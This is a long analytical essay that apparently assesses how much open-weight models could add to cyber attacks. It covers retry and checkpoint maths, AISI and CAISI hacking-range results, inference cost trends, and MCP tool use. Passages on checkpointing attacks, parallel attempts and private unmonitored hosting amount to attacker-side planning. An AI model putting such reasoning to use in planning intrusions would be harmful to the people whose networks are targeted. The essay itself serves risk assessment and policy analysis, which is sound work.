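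Attackers can often verify that a hack worked, because new access is hard to mistake. But they also need a target that resets between attempts. For example, an agent reverse-engineering a program on the attacker's own machine to find an input it will accept can make a hundred attempts in parallel. The program confirms a correct input, and nobody else sees the failures.

A live login page gives an equally clear signal but doesn't reset, so Wei and colleagues allow the agent only one attempt. That is a little strict, since most systems tolerate some failures. But even a modest risk of discovery limits how much repeated attempts help. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 32 chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of locking the attacker out permanently. Even with an unlimited budget for attempts, the attacker would get in only about 24% of the time.

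An attacker can get around this by rehearsing on a copy of the target, though the copy may differ from the original in ways that matter, or by moving on to another victim. Wei and colleagues count many identical targets as equivalent to one target that resets, so a criminal who will rob any company running a certain program can treat each company as a fresh attempt. Moving on doesn't help someone who wants one particular company's secrets, so repetition probably adds more to opportunistic crime than to espionage, at least until victims start to share warnings.

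### A worked example: the half-life model

How many attempts a long task needs depends on how quickly success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model. For every minute that a person would need for the task, the agent has the same chance of failing, so success decays like a radioactive substance:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*H*)

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time and *H* is the 50% time horizon. The agent's chance of success is one half at *t* = *H*, one quarter at 2*H*, and 1/32 at 5*H*. We would expect this if a task were a chain of small steps and the agent could not recover from failing any one of them.

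An even chance of at least one success in *k* attempts requires 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* = 1/2. That takes about 22 attempts for tasks of length 5*H* and about 44 for tasks of length 6*H*, so each doubling of the number of attempts adds only one *H* to the length of task within reach. A model with a two-hour horizon would reach ten-hour tasks with 22 attempts and roughly thirty-hour tasks with a thousand times as many.

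Two pieces of evidence initially supported the model. It fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. It also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimate of this ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

He has since withdrawn the constant failure rate. A reanalysis allowed the rate to change during a task, and it fell for every model. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the chance of success becomes

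*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*H*)^*κ*)

where *κ* = 1 gives back the original model and the fitted values cluster around 0.6. At 5*H* the chance of success is then about 16% instead of 3%. METR's logistic curve gives nearly the same figure if its steepness β is 1, which matches the ratio of horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Further out, the curves disagree badly about how many attempts are needed for an even chance:

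| Task length | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*κ* = 0.6) | METR's curve (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5*H* | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| 10*H* | 710 | 11 | 7 |
| 20*H* | 727,000 | 45 | 14 |

The last two columns suggest that repeated attempts take little compute, but they assume that all tasks of a given length are equally hard. The average failure rate might fall because an agent that gets through the early part of a task is more likely to finish. Or tasks might differ in difficulty, so that the long tasks an agent finishes are mostly the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in 2025 and pointed out that the average would then fall even if the failure rate were constant within every task.

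If the model has a 16% chance at each task of length 5*H*, an attacker who makes four attempts has an even chance of solving any given one. If the model instead always solves the same 16% of these tasks and never the rest, repeated attempts don't help. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the truth is somewhere in between, so four attempts are too few for a typical task, and even 22 may be too few for the hardest.

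### What verified checkpoints change

The example so far assumes that every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. Suppose instead that the task of length 5*H* splits into five segments of length *H*, and that the attacker can verify the result of each segment and save it. Each segment has an even chance and so needs two attempts on average. Five segments need about 10 segment attempts in expectation, compared with 32 attempts at the whole task. (The earlier figure of 22 was for an even chance of success. The average is higher because of the occasional long run of bad luck.)

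Segment attempts are also shorter than whole-task attempts. If failed attempts run to the end, the checkpointed method takes 10*H* of work on average, while retrying the whole task takes 160*H*. The gap widens for longer tasks, because the number of segment attempts grows in proportion to task length while the number of whole attempts grows exponentially. A task of length 10*H* takes an average of 20 segment attempts or 1,024 whole ones.

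A falling failure rate makes checkpoints less valuable, because each new start goes through the risky early period again. For this reason, a forum post, *on economics of a s i agents*, argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry. This is correct if each agent gets a single chance. With *κ* = 0.6, five segments in a row succeed 3% of the time, while one continuous run succeeds 16% of the time. But if the attacker can verify and retry each segment, dividing the plan is better, because the segments take 10*H* per success and the continuous run takes about 31*H*.

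The estimate of 10 attempts assumes that the segments are equally difficult, which is the case that needs the fewest attempts. If the model succeeds 80% of the time on four segments and only 7.6% of the time on the fifth, its chance of completing the whole task is still about 1/32, but the expected number of segment attempts rises to 18. If the model can't do one segment at all, checkpoints only help the attacker reach that segment faster.

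Real attacks have natural checkpoints. A stolen password keeps working until someone changes it, and an intruder who has taken over one machine doesn't have to start again from outside. Because a live network keeps its state, an attacker's successes can last, as can the consequences of its failures. Other steps are harder to verify. An agent may wrongly conclude that it has stayed unnoticed or copied the right files, and carry the error into later steps.

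I wouldn't rely on the exact ratio of 10 to 32, but the direction seems right. Current tests provide little evidence about it. The agents in AISI's range runs learned only whether they had completed the whole attack, and every run started from the beginning. An attacker who saved the state of a practice network after each verified step might get further with the same model.

### AISI's July 2026 study

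The main evidence on longer runs of open-weight models comes from AISI's July 2026 study. It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI thought might be the best open models for hacking at the time, with earlier closed models in two kinds of test.

The first used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background and little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

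The second test was the 32-step attack "The Last Ones". Each model had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 to step 11, but then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and wasn't at the frontier even then.

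AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges. It also notes that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which makes them look slightly weaker than they are. Its ranges are also undefended and have deliberate weaknesses, which makes an attack easier than on a well-defended network. Nobody has shown that these two opposite errors are of similar size.

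AISI can't tell from the runs which of two possible explanations accounts for the stall at step 11. GLM-5.2 may lack the hacking skill for the next step, in which case more tokens and attempts would achieve little, and only a new tool or further training would help. Or it may have the skill but lose track of the task over a long run. Restarting it from a saved state could then get it past that point, and AISI's result would understate what a patient attacker can do.

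Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern in a different set of tests. GLM-5.2 often completed reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack, but solved none of the challenges in the suite. Moonshot's Kimi K3 kept track of its position for longer and recovered from failed approaches, but still produced no verified solution on Irregular's harder set.

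### Do open-weight models plateau earlier?

If open models stopped benefiting from extra tokens sooner than closed ones, cheaper compute would add less to the capabilities of already released open models than the results for closed models suggest. There is little direct evidence either way, and McFadyen and colleagues tested only closed models. They counted a model's performance as flat if, near the end of the token budget, it was growing by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five were still improving at 100 million. The two exceptions were the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, which seems to have got stuck, and the newest, Mythos Preview, which was already completing most of the steps.

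Closed models can also plateau early, and older ones do so more often. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off before most of the newer ones. If the same is true of open models, the set released by 2030 would gain more from extra inference compute than the set released by 2027.

*Staying on Task* (2026) looks at a possible cause of early plateaus in open models. It gave eight open-weight models the same tasks at increasing context lengths, and accuracy fell as the context grew. Seven models went up to a nominal 128,000 tokens, and the eighth went up to a nominal 32,000 because of its context limit. But the models ran with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible, and the comparison left out closed models because they often refused the task or stopped early. The results give a reason to keep the working record short, but they can't show that open models handle long contexts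 worse than closed ones.

According to a footnote in AISI's July study, the open models still matched the same closed models as before when AISI repeated the narrow tests with its full set of 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens per task. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to gain about as much from a larger budget as Opus 4.6 does, at least on short tasks. It fell behind on the range, where Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in an earlier AISI test, well past the point where GLM-5.2 stalled.

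Kimi K3 doesn't plateau that early. In a joint test with AISI, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that it averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones" within 100 million tokens. That is about as many as Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier, but far fewer than the 28.5 steps of the best American models. Only three open models were tested, on one range, so the safest reading is that plateaus depend on the particular model and its generation. There is no evidence here that publishing a model's weights makes it worse at using tokens.

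K3 also completed the entire attack in one of its ten runs, so its average of 17 steps understates what it could achieve over repeated runs. If its true success rate is 10%, seven runs would have a slightly better than even chance of producing at least one complete attack. But one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. AISI thinks performance on the range would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

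On another CAISI test, K3 had to turn known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs into working attacks. In 41 samples, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so in 20 of 41 on average. This doesn't prove that K3 has no chance of succeeding. A model with an average success rate of 7% would still fail 41 times in a row about 5% of the time, and an attacker working on a private copy of the browser could keep trying after that many failures.

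## How fast does the same model get cheaper to run?

Longer runs and repeated attempts cost money, so when a model gets cheaper to run, an attacker with a fixed budget can do more with the same weights. Most of the steep fall in AI prices suggested by published figures comes from new models, which an attacker limited to models already released would not have.

### The price of a capability and the price of a model

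The fixed-capability cost is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that this price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year.

GPT-4 reached that score in March 2023 at a price of $37.50 per million tokens. Later models reached it at successively lower prices: GPT-4 Turbo at $15, Mistral Large at $6, Claude 3 Haiku at 50 cents, Gemini 1.5 Flash at 13 cents and, in December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 at 12 cents. Each lower price came from a different model, so someone who had to keep using GPT-4 would not have saved anything.

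The fixed-model cost is the cost of running one particular set of weights. This is the cost that matters after a freeze, because the small, cheap models already released remain available but no new ones come out.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounted for the number of tokens each model used as well as the price per token, and estimated that the price of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can host, so competition should keep their prices near cost. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found a remaining reduction of about a factor of 3 a year. A model that has already been released gets only part of that reduction, because some of it comes from better models rather than better software for running them. The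 researchers also left out some price rises, which mostly happened when cheap hosts stopped offering an old model. That makes sense for measuring technical progress, but someone who relies on a hosted copy of an old model still pays the higher price.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks both costs using 21,024 posted prices. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a wide margin of error (10% to 59%), while the prices of individual models fell by 7% a year. In the three months when the capability price fell most, the prices of models already on sale hardly changed. Over longer periods starting in 2024, individual models' prices fell faster, by 13% to 14% a year.

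The cost of running a model can fall while its list price stays the same, because the seller may keep the difference as profit. Zhu's data also mix open models with closed ones, which face no competition from other hosts of the same weights. Prices of open models can fall faster. In Epoch AI's data, the price of Llama 2-7B fell from 20 to 13 cents per million tokens between December 2023 and April 2024, and that of Llama 2-13B fell from 35 to 22 cents. Both prices fell by more than a third in about four months, but these are only two cases from a young market.

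### Repeated tests on the same weights

Anyone who rents chips and runs the weights privately pays the cost, whatever the list price:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of a chip ÷ (0.0036 × tokens per second from that chip)

If the rent on a chip stays the same, doubling its throughput halves the cost of the same output. Several organisations have tested the same model on the same type of chip more than once, which isolates the effect of better software.

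One source is MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark in which companies submit results for the same models in successive rounds. Its "offline" test supplies all the requests at once, while in its "server" test requests arrive over time and need a prompt answer. NVIDIA compares results on its GB300 system from two rounds six months apart. Another source is InferenceX, a continuous series of tests by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports how results for DeepSeek-R1 changed over four months, and *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) does the same for the first six weeks of DeepSeek V4-Pro.

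| Model | Chip | Period | Throughput multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server (NVIDIA) | GB300 | 6 months | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline (NVIDIA) | GB300 | 6 months | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server (NVIDIA) | GB300 | 6 months | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline (NVIDIA) | GB300 | 6 months | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Patel and colleagues) | B200 | 4 months | up to 2, at some speeds |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Patel and colleagues) | H200 | 4 months | 1.0 |
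| DeepSeek V4-Pro (Shan and colleagues) | B200 | 6 weeks | 1.7 |

The H200 result is the most useful for forecasting. The H200 is from NVIDIA's older Hopper generation, and Patel and colleagues explain that its software was already close to the theoretical limit for this model. The large gains came on newer chips, which engineers were still learning to use. It would therefore be a mistake to square the 2.77 and expect DeepSeek-R1 to become nearly eight times cheaper every year.

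The largest MLPerf figure also reflects the skill of one operator, the cloud company Nebius. CoreWeave, another cloud company, reports a doubling on the same test over the same six months. The offline figures, which are lower, would better represent an attacker with time to spare.

Hopper chips have kept improving on at least one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Patel and colleagues saw steady gains with it on both Hopper and the newer Blackwell chips over several versions of vLLM, a popular free serving program. Some very large gains only reflect a very slow starting point. Shan and colleagues report that in 26 days, AMD's MI355X chip became more than 100 times faster at running V4-Pro, but on the first day it had produced one or two tokens per second for each user.

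### What serving software can still save

To produce a token, a chip has to read the weights it needs from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Batching lets the chip serve many requests with each read. Each user waits longer for each token, but the chip produces far more tokens in total. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, each chip produced 5,900 tokens per second when each user received about 25 per second, and 200 when each user received 260.

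Batching therefore favours an attacker who runs many slow attempts in parallel over one who runs a single agent. The previous section's hundred offline attempts on a program would fill a batch by themselves. But batching is already standard practice, and its gains end when the chip runs out of arithmetic capacity or memory for the separate requests.

Caching matters even more for agents, because most of the text the scaffold sends each turn is unchanged from the turn before. A server can store its earlier work on that text and process only what is new. SemiAnalysis has built a test from recorded coding-agent sessions, with a median input of 140,000 tokens, and calculates that a perfect cache could cover 99.2% of the input in the median case. Adding a cache would save a lot on a server that lacks one, but good hosts already get most of that saving.

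In speculative decoding, a fast method predicts the next few tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. NVIDIA's version predicts up to three. The technique uses arithmetic capacity that is idle when batches are small. Large batches leave little of that capacity idle, and Shan and colleagues found that checking the predictions could then take more time than it saved.

Private users who run one job at a time may have more to gain. TileRT compiles an entire model into a single routine that stays on the chip. SemiAnalysis reports that it produced 340 tokens per second for one user on an eight-chip server, three times the best conventional result at the same numerical precision. It improves speed more than cost, since a conventional system serving 12 requests at once still produced more tokens per chip. TileRT supports only a few models because each new design takes a lot of engineering.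 A freeze would make this work more worthwhile, because an engineer could tune one model for years without a newer model making the work obsolete.

### Quantization and the memory sum

Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so one trillion parameters take 2 terabytes. The table shows how much memory the weights need in smaller formats, and how many 80-gigabyte H100 chips it takes to hold them.

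| Bits per parameter | Memory for one trillion parameters | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 25 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 |

These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for data from the requests they are processing. Still, going from 16 bits to 4 lets the model run on one eight-chip server instead of several servers. The chips also read less data per token. For GLM-5, SemiAnalysis estimates about 42 gigabytes at 8 bits and 21 at 4.

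This saving can happen only once. Four bits allow only 16 values per number, so further cuts leave very little room to represent the weights. Many future models will also be released with the saving already made. DeepSeek released V4-Pro with most of its weights at 4 bits, so later quantization can save little more, and tests of the model already reflect any accuracy lost to the format.

For models released in larger formats, how much quantization harms agent work is less certain than how much memory it saves. Short question-and-answer tests are a poor guide to the harm, because an agent can build on its own mistakes for hundreds of steps. Suppose quantization halves the cost of a run but raises the agent's failure rate by 10% throughout a task. Under Ord's half-life model with a constant failure rate, the chance of completing a task five times as long as the original time horizon drops from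 3.1% to 2.2%. The cost per success still falls by about 29%. For a task ten times as long as the horizon, the extra failures cancel the saving. The 10% is an assumption, but the example shows why a small loss per step could matter for long attacks and hardly at all for short, repetitive abuse.

### Keeping part of the model in ordinary memory

Most large open models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, but at 8 bits per parameter it reads only 42 gigabytes of weights per token, so it uses about 42 billion parameters at a time. The owner of a small machine can therefore keep the parts that every token needs in the fast memory attached to the AI chip and the experts in ordinary computer memory, which costs less.

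Reading weights from ordinary memory limits speed. A server running GLM-5 at 4 bits must read 21 gigabytes of weights per token. An eight-chip B200 server can read 64 terabytes per second from its fast memory, which in theory would allow about 3,000 tokens per second for one user. A good server could plausibly read half a terabyte per second from ordinary memory, which would allow at most 24 tokens per second if all the weights were read from there. Keeping some weights on the chip would help, but would not close the gap. Batching also helps less than usual, because different requests often need different experts.

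At 24 tokens per second, a machine generates about two million tokens a day. That may be enough for a patient person who wants a model that no company can monitor. Such a machine lowers the upfront cost of running a model privately, but each token still costs far more than it would in a busy data centre.

### Newer chips

Software can only speed up a given chip so much, so over several years most of the saving has to come from better chips. NVIDIA reports that on DeepSeek-R1, Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300, produced 4.7 times as many tokens per chip as Hopper in the offline test and 5.2 times as many in the server test. MLPerf did not verify the Hopper figures, and newer chips cost more, so the cost per token falls by less than these ratios suggest.

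SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* compares performance per dollar instead. Running the same model on agent work, the B300 delivered 12 times as much per dollar as the H100. SemiAnalysis attributes this to four years of hardware progress and a change from 8-bit to 4-bit format. The combined gain is a factor of about 1.9 a year. If the format change accounts for a factor of 2, the chips improved by a factor of 6, or about 1.6 a year.

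Some published ratios are far larger. Converge Digest lists a cost reduction of up to 35 times from Hopper to the GB300, but that figure is for work that needs very fast replies. Older chips do badly at such speeds, and an attacker who can wait has no reason to pay for fast replies.

An old model benefits from a new chip only if someone adapts the software. GLM-5.1, for example, has already disappeared from SemiAnalysis' main tests because newer versions replaced it. After a freeze on open releases, engineers would probably keep adapting software for the last open models, since ordinary businesses would have nothing newer to download. Older open models might not get this work, but that would hardly matter if a better open model cost less to run.

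### What an attack might cost

AISI's cost estimates give a sense of the amounts involved. An attack that took 1.4 billion tokens, as many as 14 full runs of "The Last Ones", would cost about:

| Model | AISI's estimate per 100 million tokens | Cost of 1.4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $644 |
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $1,190 |

AISI warns that actual costs may vary. It used the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models with other hosts. The models also need different numbers of tokens for the same job. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, a larger gap than their prices per token would suggest. On the tasks V4-Pro shared with Opus 4.5, V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures exclude the cost of failed runs.

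AISI's figure for V4-Pro is consistent with an estimate of the computing cost, though it looks too low to be true. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the cost of running V4-Pro on agent work at about 1.1 cents on B300 chips, apparently per million tokens, and AISI's figure works out at 1.2 cents. Costs this low depend on cached input and full batches. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gives $1.41 for the same model and chip, more than 100 times as much, at 200 tokens per second per user and with short separate prompts that leave less to reuse.

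If DeepSeek already sells V4-Pro at close to cost, the price can't fall much until the cost of running the model does. GLM-5.2's price may have more room to fall. In AISI's estimates, it costs 39 times as much per token as V4-Pro, yet the earlier GLM-5 has less than half as many parameters as V4-Pro. If GLM-5.2 is about the size of GLM-5, much of the $644 is probably the seller's markup, not the cost of computing. A rival host could then cut the bill by more than several years of chip improvements would.

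An attacker who wants privacy has to pay for whole servers, even when they sit idle. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so its weights take about 800 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, too much for one server of eight H100s. At the rate Wei and colleagues paid for an H100, at most $4.50 an hour, two servers would cost up to $1,728 a day. An attack that costs $17 through a shared service could therefore cost a hundred times as much on private machines, unless the attacker has enough work to keep them busy. This gives criminals a reason to use commercial hosts, where someone might notice them.

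### The memory shortage

A shortage of memory chips in 2026 works against all of these savings. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and SemiAnalysis wrote in August that the price of that memory was still rising. A private machine that holds a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits needs at least 500 gigabytes of memory, so every extra dollar per gigabyte adds at least $500 to the machine's price.

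How much a higher chip rent raises the cost per token depends on how much the software can still improve. On an H200 running DeepSeek-R1, where throughput has stopped rising, a 20% higher rent makes every token 20% more expensive. On a B200 running V4-Pro, throughput rose 1.7-fold in the first six weeks, enough to offset a 70% higher rent. Costs may therefore already be rising for people who use older chips or build their own machines, while users of the newest data centres still pay less than a year ago.

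Zhu's list prices are consistent with a pause in the price decline, since the prices of individual models fell by only 0.3% in total over the first seven months of 2026. This is weak evidence about costs, because sellers may have held their prices steady as their costs fell. A shortage is also a poor guide to the long run, because high prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories. It could delay the savings by a few years, but the more efficient chips and software would still exist when supply recovered.

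### A yearly rate for forecasts

A reasonable estimate is that running the same model gets cheaper by a factor of 1.1 to 2 a year, averaged over several years, with a best guess of about 1.4. The low end is close to the fall in individual models' list prices. The high end is slightly above the rate from the H100-to-B300 comparison, including the change of format. The best guess is a little below the 1.6 a year attributed to the chips alone, because attackers often use older hardware and memory may stay expensive. Improvements in serving software can also cut a newly released model's running cost by a factor of 1.5 to 3 during its first year, but only once. The cost could rise in a year of shortage.

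After five years, the $644 attack with GLM-5.2 would cost about $400 at the low-end rate, $120 at the best-guess rate and $20 at the high-end rate. The difference matters mainly to people who want to repeat the attack against thousands of targets.

The saving can also pay for longer runs. If the same model gets cheaper to run by a factor of 1.4 a year, the same money buys twice as many tokens after about two years. In AISI's hacking tests, doubling the tokens lengthened the time horizons of recent closed models by about 50%. Treating Epoch AI's 40-fold yearly fall as a saving on a fixed model would wrongly imply more than five such doublings a year.

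## What can an old model reach as new tools appear?

Cheaper tokens let a fixed model work longer on tasks it could already attempt, while a new tool can let it attempt tasks it previously couldn't, such as sending a payment or moving a robot arm. The added danger depends on how well an old model can use tools that were absent from its training, and on whether the services behind those tools grant it access.

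### How a model uses a tool it has never seen

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting models to tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024. Until then every new data source had needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. A program that offers tools in this format is called an MCP server. The original specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024), contains a harmless example about the weather:

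1. The scaffold asks a server which tools it has. The server returns a name, "get_weather", a one-line description, and a form with one required entry, "location", which takes a city name or zip code.
2. The scaffold copies all this into the model's input, next to the user's question.
3. The model writes a structured call, with the tool's name and "New York" as the location.
4. The scaffold passes the call to the server, which returns a short text: 72°F, partly cloudy.
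5. The scaffold adds the text to the record, and the model uses it to answer.

To use a new tool, a model only has to read the tool's description and supply the required inputs. The scaffold handles the protocol, so a model trained before the Model Context Protocol (MCP) existed can use MCP tools, and later revisions of the protocol need not affect it. If the model supplies invalid inputs, the server can return an error that explains the problem. The current MCP draft recommends showing such errors to the model so that it can try again.

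Some tools require the model to carry information from one call to the next. The protocol no longer has sessions, so a server can't use the connection to identify which calls belong together. A shopping tool may therefore return a basket number that the model has to copy into every later call. An old model that loses track of long tasks could leave the number out of a later call.

### Growth in the supply of tools

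*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers. It separates tools that only read or analyse from "action" tools, which change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

| Measure | Start of period | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
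| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers built with AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Action tools make up only 36% of the tools on offer, so developers favour them when they choose what to install. But Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers, and he counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, although an installed tool may never be used. A language model sorted the tools into reading, reasoning and action, and human experts agreed with it 81% of the time. The direction of the trend is probably right, but the 65% could easily be several points off.

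Other counts vary with what they include. The security company Ox found 15,465 servers in three registries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* gives more than 21,000 for one directory and 23,000 for another. Arcade's *The State of MCP Tools* claims over 43,400. Few of these seem to be good, since only 0.5% earned the top grade, but Arcade is a vendor with an interest in finding faults, and its grade measures readiness for business customers, which may not matter to a criminal.

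Growth has continued since Stein's count. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP rose from over 90 million in November 2025 to over 700 million one year later. The best figure for actual use is for a closed model, Anthropic's Claude, which handled more than 1.2 billion tool calls a month through MCP connections in early 2026, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*.

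The number of tools matters less than it seems. Stein classes 67% of them as software and IT tools, and many do nearly the same job. One connector can also replace thousands of separate tools. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* notes that the automation company Zapier lists 30,000 tools for 7,000 services. A model that can write code can often make a missing tool, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats as one way to improve an agent without retraining it.

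### Can older open models handle unfamiliar tools?

A model's age matters surprisingly little for simple tool calls. *MCP Bridge* (2025) compared models on 300 MCP tasks in six categories. Llama-3.3-70B got 81% right and beat the newer Kimi K2 and Llama 4, even though Meta released it within days of MCP and its training data can have contained almost nothing about the protocol.

Longer jobs are much harder. If a job needs ten calls and each has an 81% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 12%. This is too pessimistic because a model can recover from some errors, but it helps explain why scores drop on realistic work. *MCPMark* (2025) tested models on tasks in real services such as databases, code repositories and a web browser. Kimi K2 completed 22% of them on a single attempt, DeepSeek V3.1 17% and GLM-4.5 16%, while the best closed model completed 53%. With four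 attempts per task, Kimi K2 succeeded at least once on 32% of the tasks but every time on only 13%. The 13% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who wants to run the agent unsupervised on a live service.

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, which clearly predates MCP. The model scored 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.63 for Kimi K2, but it is also far smaller, so its age explains only part of the gap. Strong models followed the required format more than 98% of the time. Weaker models performed worse on tasks that involved more servers.

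Newer open models have nearly caught up with closed ones. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks. Each task offered 6 to 37 tools, only 2 to 8 of them relevant, and the instructions never named the relevant ones. GLM-5.1 passed 75.6% of the tasks, compared with 82.2% for the best closed model. Two earlier open models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, stayed below 65%. GLM-5.1 would still be available after a freeze in 2027, so the weaker tool use of models from 2024 and 2025 would hardly limit the most that released models could do.

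Better tool interfaces can help an old model only to a limited extent. Only 37% of GLM-5.1's failures on MCP-Atlas came from tool calls, such as malformed entries or the wrong choice of tool. In the rest, the model misunderstood the task, stopped too soon or drew the wrong conclusion from what the tools returned. Removing every tool-call failure would raise its score to about 85% at most.

#### Too many tools at once

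Each tool description takes up space in the model's input. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the descriptions of 120 tools for managing cloud networks took up more than 166,000 tokens with some of Alibaba's Qwen models. As descriptions filled more of the input, the share of cases in which a model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

Studies differ on how many tools a model can handle before its performance drops. *ToolDreamer* (2025) found that Qwen3 performed steadily until about 50 tools, when it ran out of space. In *TimeART* (2026), the small Qwen3 8B fell from 43.5% to 40.3% when the number of tools for analysing data over time rose from 5 to 21. The similarity of the tools may explain the difference. ToolDreamer padded its lists with randomly chosen irrelevant tools, which are easy to rule out, while TimeART's tools all belonged to one field. In *Beyond Static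 Tools* (2026), a library of 500 tools sometimes worked less well than one of 100, which the paper also attributes to near-duplicates, such as two calculators with slightly different assumptions.

Anyone who controls the scaffold can avoid most of this. The scaffold can search the library first and show the model only a few candidates, or its owner can pick the tools by hand. Someone who runs one kind of fraud needs only a handful of tools. Rewriting the tool descriptions also helps. *JTPRO* (2026) improved prompts and tool descriptions together and raised the success rate of OpenAI's o3-mini by 13 points with 1,000 tools.

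A simpler format can also help models that struggle with an unfamiliar one. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) replaced structured tool calls with a list of tools, and models wrote "yes" or "no" beside each name. Accuracy rose from 69% to 87.5%, roughly tripling the odds of success. Open-weight models gained 26 percentage points, and leading closed models gained 11. An old open model may therefore be better at using tools than it appears, because the test used a format it handles badly.

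### Which tools add a new kind of harm?

Most tools save labour. In *The Zuplo State of MCP Report* (josh, 2026), a survey by a company that sells API management software, 58% of MCP developers were wrapping existing APIs. An attacker could already have written a script to use the same service, and the tool saves them the programming. Saving that work can still matter a great deal for crimes whose profit depends on volume.

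**Browser and desktop control.** In Stein's data on servers from registered companies, the share of downloads going to action tools rose from 21% to 71%, largely because of browser and desktop tools such as Microsoft's Playwright, which operates a web browser. These tools also do the most to keep an old model current, because a model that can use a browser can reach websites that didn't exist when it was trained. On MCPMark's browser tasks, though, Kimi K2 succeeded only 30% of the time and DeepSeek V3.1 only 7%. A person could do anything an agent does in a browser, so the added harm comes from scale, because agents can open more accounts, fill in more forms and contact more victims.

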